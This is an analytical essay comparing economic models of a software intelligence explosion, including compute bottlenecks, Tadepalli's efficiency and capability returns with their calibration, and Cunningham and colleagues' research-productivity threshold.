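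Economists often represent such cases with a formula whose parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace another. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, which means that labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited AI labour would speed up research by a factor of 2^(1/0.2), or 32. Software progress could therefore become about 30 times as fast and then stop accelerating, which would still be dramatic even if it did not meet the definition of an explosion.

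Eth and Davidson reply that experiments need less compute as software improves. If algorithms improved until a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, any researcher with one could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before starting them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small runs may often be enough. Research on prompting or on tools around the model needs relatively few large runs.

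The laptop argument depends on which experiments researchers need. As software improves, experiments at GPT-3's level of capability take less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. But if researchers need to test each idea in a training run as large as the newest model's, better software makes that model more capable without reducing the compute each test takes. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports research suggesting that such large tests are commonly needed, because the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and confirm.

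Each increase in compute also let past researchers test methods that nobody could test before, and they may have taken the easiest gains at each scale. Researchers with fixed hardware would have to keep searching at the same scale, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this could make returns diminish faster than in the historical data.

### Progress that came from larger training runs

Compute can also limit progress through the final training run. Epoch AI's essay on software progress makes two opposing arguments about r. One is that earlier estimates of r often use software progress of 3× a year, while the essay's best guess is 10×, and a faster rate raises r and makes an explosion look more likely. The essay describes the increase in r as several-fold, but r depends on the logarithm of the rate, so going from 3× to 10× roughly doubles it.

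The opposing argument is that some measured software progress came from training larger models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with model size. Takeoff models of a software intelligence explosion count that progress as the result of researchers' work. Once training compute stops growing, this progress stops too, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

The size of this effect determines whether r stays above 1. If staff are the only research input and software improves 10× a year, r stays above 1 unless more than 63% of the progress, in log terms, came from growing training compute. At 3× a year, 22% is enough to bring r below 1.

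Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give a rough idea of the share. They found a rate of 1.58× a year for a developer with a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP and 2.1× for one at the frontier. The first rate is about 60% of the second in log terms. Reducing the measured rates in the same proportion lowers r from 2.7 to 1.6 if the measured rate is 10× a year, and from 1.3 to 0.8 if it is 3×. These numbers are only illustrative, because a fixed budget larger than 10^18 FLOP would have gained more.

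A commenter on the 2023 blog post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes a stronger version of the argument. The commenter says that studies of how much compute an old capability needs help predict costs but do not show what would have happened without better hardware. In the commenter's example, computers stopped improving in 2011, when a leading graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory. If half of progress came from algorithms, researchers with those cards should have achieved everything since then, including GPT-4, at half the speed. The commenter finds this absurd because many ideas would have been impossible to test or would have looked useless at small scale.

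The example is persuasive about long periods, but a software intelligence explosion would begin with far more hardware than researchers had in 2011, so the relevant question is how much undiscovered progress is possible with the chips available when it starts. Another commenter on the same post points out that much software research needs many small runs rather than one large one, and a large stock of chips can support those even if it never grows.

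The Epoch AI essay describes other ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers might find methods that bring large gains at the current scale, or many small improvements that work at every scale. Its author suspects both are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already. This argument is weaker if AI researchers are far more numerous or more able than today's human researchers. AI could also improve training data and build better tasks for reinforcement learning, and those gains may depend less on scale.

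Given these arguments, the essay's author considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before but does not think the bottlenecks rule one out, and still gives about a 15% chance to extreme acceleration, such as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. The sensitivity figures are consistent with this uncertainty. If fixed experiment compute cuts r by two-thirds, even 10× a year is too slow for an explosion before any correction for training compute, but if AI researchers can mostly avoid the need for large experiments, 10× is fast enough even after a sizeable correction.

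### Limits on speed

An explosion could still take a long time to develop, because some research has to happen in sequence. The usual law of motion sets no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could improve software without bound in five minutes, before any experiment could finish. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the benefit of extra research effort depends on how good the software already is, so suddenly adding many researchers cannot cause a sudden improvement. This is more realistic but harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report that similarly concludes that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI has automated the research.

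Training new models also takes time. A large pre-training run can last several months, and each generation of AI researchers may have to wait for one before it can benefit from its own discoveries. Eth and Davidson think developers could gradually shorten the runs. If training efficiency improved 30-fold, for example, a developer could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. A two-month run would then take about 20 days. Capability would grow more slowly, however, because about a third of the software progress, in log terms, would go into saving time.

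## A takeoff model with separate efficiency and capability terms

In a takeoff model with one software parameter, doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this lets quantity replace quality without limit. If only the total number of researcher-equivalents mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace any strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do.

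### Research as a set of tasks

The model has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips for running AI. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Multiplying efficiency by the compute those chips provide gives the supply of AI labour, X, in researcher-equivalents.

The tasks complement each other, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. A parameter σ, between 0 and 1, sets how far it can. At 0, the most neglected task determines the output of the whole project. If the company assigns its people and chips as well as possible, research output is

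R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

This holds while AI labour is plentiful enough for humans to work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do so many tasks that there is too little AI labour for each, humans also do some of them, and output is L + X.

When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L). The table uses this version with L = 1, so an output of 4 means four times what the human researchers would produce alone.

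| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with 10 units of AI labour | Output with 1,000 units | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 | 10,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output by only about 10%. With 10 units of AI labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to output, because there aren't enough AI workers to use the new abilities. Output becomes very large only when both AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do increase.

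### Why both have to improve fast enough

Tadepalli keeps the law of motion from the one-parameter models, so the technology level A grows at the rate δ × R^λ / A^β. As A rises, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ).

Research output can't exceed the total supply of labour, L + X. Since L is fixed and X grows with efficiency, this limit eventually rises in proportion to A^η. Output also can't exceed L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), the most that humans could support with unlimited AI labour. This second limit rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)).

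In the long run, output grows only as fast as the slower of the two limits. Putting this into the law of motion shows that progress keeps accelerating only if

λη > β and λμ/(1−σ) > β.

Dividing each left-hand side by β gives the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β). A software intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that only humans can do limit output. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If the capability returns are 0.5 and λ is 1, each doubling of cumulative research raises that limit by only 41%. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so even at the higher rate of output it takes about 1.4 times as long.

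If capability improves fast enough and efficiency does not, AI can eventually do nearly every task, but the same chips have to be divided among all of them. The supply of AI labour then grows too slowly to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

Both conditions concern the long run. Before then, output growth depends on a mixture of the two limits, so rapid capability gains could speed up progress for a while even if efficiency returns are below 1. This speedup could be large, though it would not count as an explosion in the model.

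### Estimating the two returns

The technology level A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. When growth is steady, ratios of growth rates can be used instead, as with r in the one-parameter models. The efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. The capability returns equal the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by (1−σ) times the growth rate of research input. For the growth rate of research input, Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at leading AI companies, which is 0.86 a year as a natural-log rate.

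The growth rate of efficiency is a weighted average of four published estimates.

| Evidence | Natural-log rate a year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of open models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, without hardware gains | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute for language models, 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
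| Retraining experiments, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.09× | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5× | |

Only the price estimate concerns running compute, which the takeoff model requires, but it gets half the weight because it comes from a small set of open models over a short period. The efficiency returns are then 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to estimate because no public list of AI research tasks records which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

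The amount of work that a longer horizon automates depends on how research hours are spread across short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), and estimates k from METR tasks that skilled people have completed under timed conditions. The estimate is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

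Horizons have grown at a rate of 1.93 a year since 2023, doubling every 131 days. Only software's share of that growth, which Tadepalli puts at 46%, would continue if training compute stopped growing. The value of σ is 0.61, borrowed from GATE because nobody has estimated it for AI research. The capability returns are therefore

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86),

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. By these estimates, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient and raises the limit set by human-only tasks 11-fold.

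To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from ranges based on the published evidence and repeated this 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

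Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median capability returns are well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ extend further down than up. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

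The paper puts more confidence in its finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

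Efficiency returns of 1.07 would produce only a slow acceleration. If efficiency is the bottleneck, λ is 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, then each later doubling would take about 4% less time than the one before. All the doublings together would take nearly two years.

### How much the inputs matter

The 0.09 estimate in the efficiency average needs the most scrutiny, because the experiments behind it were meant to explain the same progress in language models that the 0.99 estimate measures. Averaging the two mixes a total with one of its parts. The experiments also left out better post-training and measured training compute, not running compute. Still, there is a case for including the estimate, because gains that depend on larger training runs would stop if training compute stopped growing.

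Without this estimate, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, efficiency would grow by 1.08 a year and the efficiency returns would rise to 1.26. The share of draws in which both conditions hold would rise from 49% to roughly 60%. In the example above, all the doublings would take seven and a half months instead of nearly two years.

| Change to the inputs | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
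|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Leave out the 0.09 estimate | 1.26 | 3.45 |
| Use only the price estimate | 1.36 | 3.45 |
| Count past growth in experiment compute as research input | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Use horizon growth from 2019 to 2025 | 1.07 | 2.3 |
| Estimate k from tasks over one hour instead of four | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| Set σ to 0 | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| Make both of the last two changes | 1.07 | 0.5 |

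The interval for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, is probably too narrow. Tadepalli averaged the uncertainty within each source, which leaves out the disagreement between sources. The interval does not include the 0.09 estimate. With a wider interval, efficiency would probably account for more than 45% of the uncertainty.

The growth of research input may also be more uncertain than the paper assumes. According to an appendix, research and engineering staff grow by only about 23% a year across the whole sector, compared with 140% at the leading companies. Many organisations contribute to the efficiency of open models, so the sector is arguably the better match for a price estimate based on those models. Using its growth rate would raise the efficiency returns to about 4.4. The simulation's range for input growth, 0.64 to 1.15 a year, excludes the sector's rate.

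For the capability term, k is estimated from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Including tasks down to one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52, so that each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. With the lower k, the capability condition fails if σ is below about 0.47. The longest task with a measured human time took 18.5 hours, and the best models had reached horizons of about 16 hours by early 2026. The assumed distribution therefore matters most at task lengths for which there is almost no data.

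METR's tasks also differ from most research in that they have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and need little outside context. A sample of 246 real issues from open-source software projects gives a higher k of 1.87, but the developers were asked to choose issues that would take no more than two hours, so long tasks are largely missing.

Figures from Anthropic allow a rough check that does not rely on task lengths. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. The rest of the work therefore fell from 99% to 74% of the total, a rate of about 0.70 a year. At the growth rates in the calibration, the human-only share should have shrunk at 2.5 a year.

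If 46% of the slower rate came from software, the capability returns would be about 0.95 instead of 3.45. This check is weak because it covers five months at one company and measures what staff let AI do, which may lag behind what AI could do. The formula for long tasks may also fit badly when AI has only begun to work alone. But the check is still a reason to doubt that capability growth exceeds the threshold by as much as the horizon data suggest.

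Tadepalli concludes from the central estimates that governments that want to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency gains, and that cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. But the necessary cut is very uncertain. It would be 21% if the returns are 1.26, and 60% if they are at the top of the paper's interval. If capability is the bottleneck, slowing capability growth would do more.

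### How the two terms relate to the two measures

The paper's "efficiency" roughly corresponds to the fixed-capability measure and its "capability" to the fixed-budget measure, with two important differences.

The fixed-capability measure can track the compute needed to train a model or the compute needed to run it, and the efficiency term has to be based on the compute needed to run it. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, but the new model takes just as much compute to run, the company gains no AI labour from the saving and the efficiency term does not change.

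The other difference is in how improvements in quality are classified. Suppose a new model writes better code than its predecessor at the same running cost. On a graph of capability against compute, this is an upward move, so it counts as a gain on a fixed budget. Tadepalli counts it as efficiency, because AI could already write code and now produces more useful work per unit of compute. Tadepalli counts an improvement as a capability gain only if AI can now do a task it previously couldn't.

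This is because the model assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so doing the task superbly is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. The objection about Radford and the students therefore still applies within each task, as the paper acknowledges. The assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, but some tasks, such as choosing a research direction, may require a quality that no number of cheap attempts can match.

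| Kind of progress | Measure it belongs to | Term in Tadepalli's model |
|---|---|---|
| Less running compute for the same result | Fixed-capability, running | Efficiency |
| Less training compute for the same result | Fixed-capability, training | Neither directly |
| Better work on tasks AI can already do, at the same cost | Fixed-budget | Efficiency |
| New tasks within reach at the same training compute | Fixed-budget | Capability |

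Falling prices at a fixed score reflect an improvement in quality only if a developer could have used that improvement to offer the old quality more cheaply. When a model does a task better than any earlier model could at any price, there is no earlier price to compare it with. The 0.92 figure may therefore miss part of what the paper calls efficiency.

The capability term starts from the gain on a fixed budget. Software accounts for 46% of horizon growth, so a developer's horizon would grow about 2.4-fold a year if its training compute stayed constant. Given the distribution of task lengths, that growth would reduce the human-only share by about 69% a year.

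The calibration uses rates of training progress in two places. It uses one rate to calculate the 46%, and it gives three others half the weight in the efficiency average, in place of better evidence on running compute. The next table changes only the rate used for the 46% and holds the growth of horizons and training compute fixed. The last column shows the result of mistakenly using the new rate as the whole growth rate of efficiency.

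| Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed capability | Capability returns | Efficiency returns if misused there |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 10× | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 16× | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 60× | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Even a catch-up rate of 60× barely changes the forecast when it is correctly applied to the capability term, because capability returns were already above 1 and efficiency remains the bottleneck. If the catch-up rate is instead treated as an efficiency rate, any value of 10× or more makes an explosion look almost certain. The long dispute over catch-up rates therefore matters much less to this model than the limited evidence on running costs.

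### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out compute for experiments. Tadepalli describes it as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, so the 49% result assumes that experiments never become the bottleneck. Adding past growth in experiment compute to the research input lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80, as the table of input changes shows. This adjustment corrects the estimate of past returns but doesn't model how a shortage of experiment compute would affect an explosion.

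The model also leaves out research judgement better than any human's. Its capability term includes only tasks that humans can do, so an AI that chose research directions far better than the best scientists would count only as more efficient at that task. The AI Futures Project expects this kind of judgement to drive much of the acceleration.

AI never fully automates research in the model, because the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks without reaching zero. If AI could do every task, the limit set by human work would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. That condition holds in 56% of draws, so full automation would make an explosion somewhat more likely but would not guarantee one.

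The mismatch between the periods covered by the staff growth and price data is even larger for the three training estimates, which go back to 2012. The paper's description of its data as "somewhat cobbled together" is fair.

### A threshold for research productivity

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues model how strongly each step in the feedback loop responds to the one before, rather than modelling tasks. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, the percentage increase in research effort from a small gain in AI capability, and the gain in capability from a small percentage increase in software efficiency.

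They set the returns to research at 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research input both tripled each year. For the last number, they estimate that raising the natural logarithm of compute by one adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that better software has the same effect. The remaining number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

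The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above it. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they also think the effect per point has been growing, so the latest points could add more than the average.

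Recalculating the 15% threshold by changing only the disputed software rate would be a mistake. Replacing 3× with 10× would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But at 6.5 points for each log unit, software progress of 10× a year would add 15 points a year on a fixed budget, which is more than the 14 points a year the frontier has gained from software and compute together.

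When the lines on the graph are parallel, multiplying the software rate by the slope gives the capability gained each year on a fixed budget. The threshold is then the growth rate of research input divided by this gain, and does not depend on the fixed-capability rate. Ho and colleagues' estimate from the Llama families, 0.297 units a year, is about 7.1 points on the public index. Dividing the growth rate of research input, 1.10, by 7.1 again gives a threshold of 15%, even though they found a software rate of 6× instead of 3×. The faster gain implied for the period after April 2024, about 10.6 points a year, lowers the threshold to around 10%, close to the 9% estimate.

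Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the effect of capability on research, using a formula that combines AI quality and quantity. In this formula, one more index point is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more copies. The effect on research effort also depends on how much of the research budget is spent on running AI. Even at 35%, that share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes its share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

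This second method again assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. An experiment they cite, on the NanoGPT speedrun, is evidence against this. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains. Giving the same AI more compute to run on soon stopped helping, as Tadepalli would expect when the AI cannot do some of the necessary tasks.

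An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues separates training efficiency from running efficiency. The feedback loops in that version add together, so gains in running efficiency can push progress over the threshold even when the loop through capability is too weak to do so alone. In Tadepalli's model, running efficiency and capability can't make up for each other. The two results are compatible because they concern different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress is accelerating now, given how strongly each input currently matters. Tadepalli asks what happens after AI has advanced a long way, by which time the scarcer input limits progress.

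They also give an example of how an acceleration could stall. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the run would still need half its original compute. Progress would surge and then stop until AI learned to improve the other process.

Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They find none of the possible bottlenecks convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the productivity gains are still below the threshold but probably approaching it. Their main quantitative case still uses a single r, applied after full automation. They calculate that, if r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there are no other bottlenecks, progress would become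 ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Newer evidence suggests that AI's contribution has grown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up.

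Davidson breaks the feedback loop into steps much like those of Cunningham and colleagues and considers what the METR assessment implies for each. The assessment provides the clearest new evidence on the first step, because a modest rise in the capability index seems to have added a lot of research labour. It provides less new evidence on whether extra labour can make up for limited compute. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme compute bottlenecks. Compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace.

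The assessment also complicates any update of these calibrations. Both use growth rates from years when humans did nearly all the research, so human staff was a reasonable measure of research labour. Suppose AI doubles a company's research effort over a year in which its staff grows at the usual rate of 0.86. Research input then grows by 1.55, and efficiency would have to improve 4.7-fold, instead of 2.4-fold, for the efficiency returns to reach 1. Combining the latest software rates with headcount alone would therefore make an explosion look more likely than the evidence supports.
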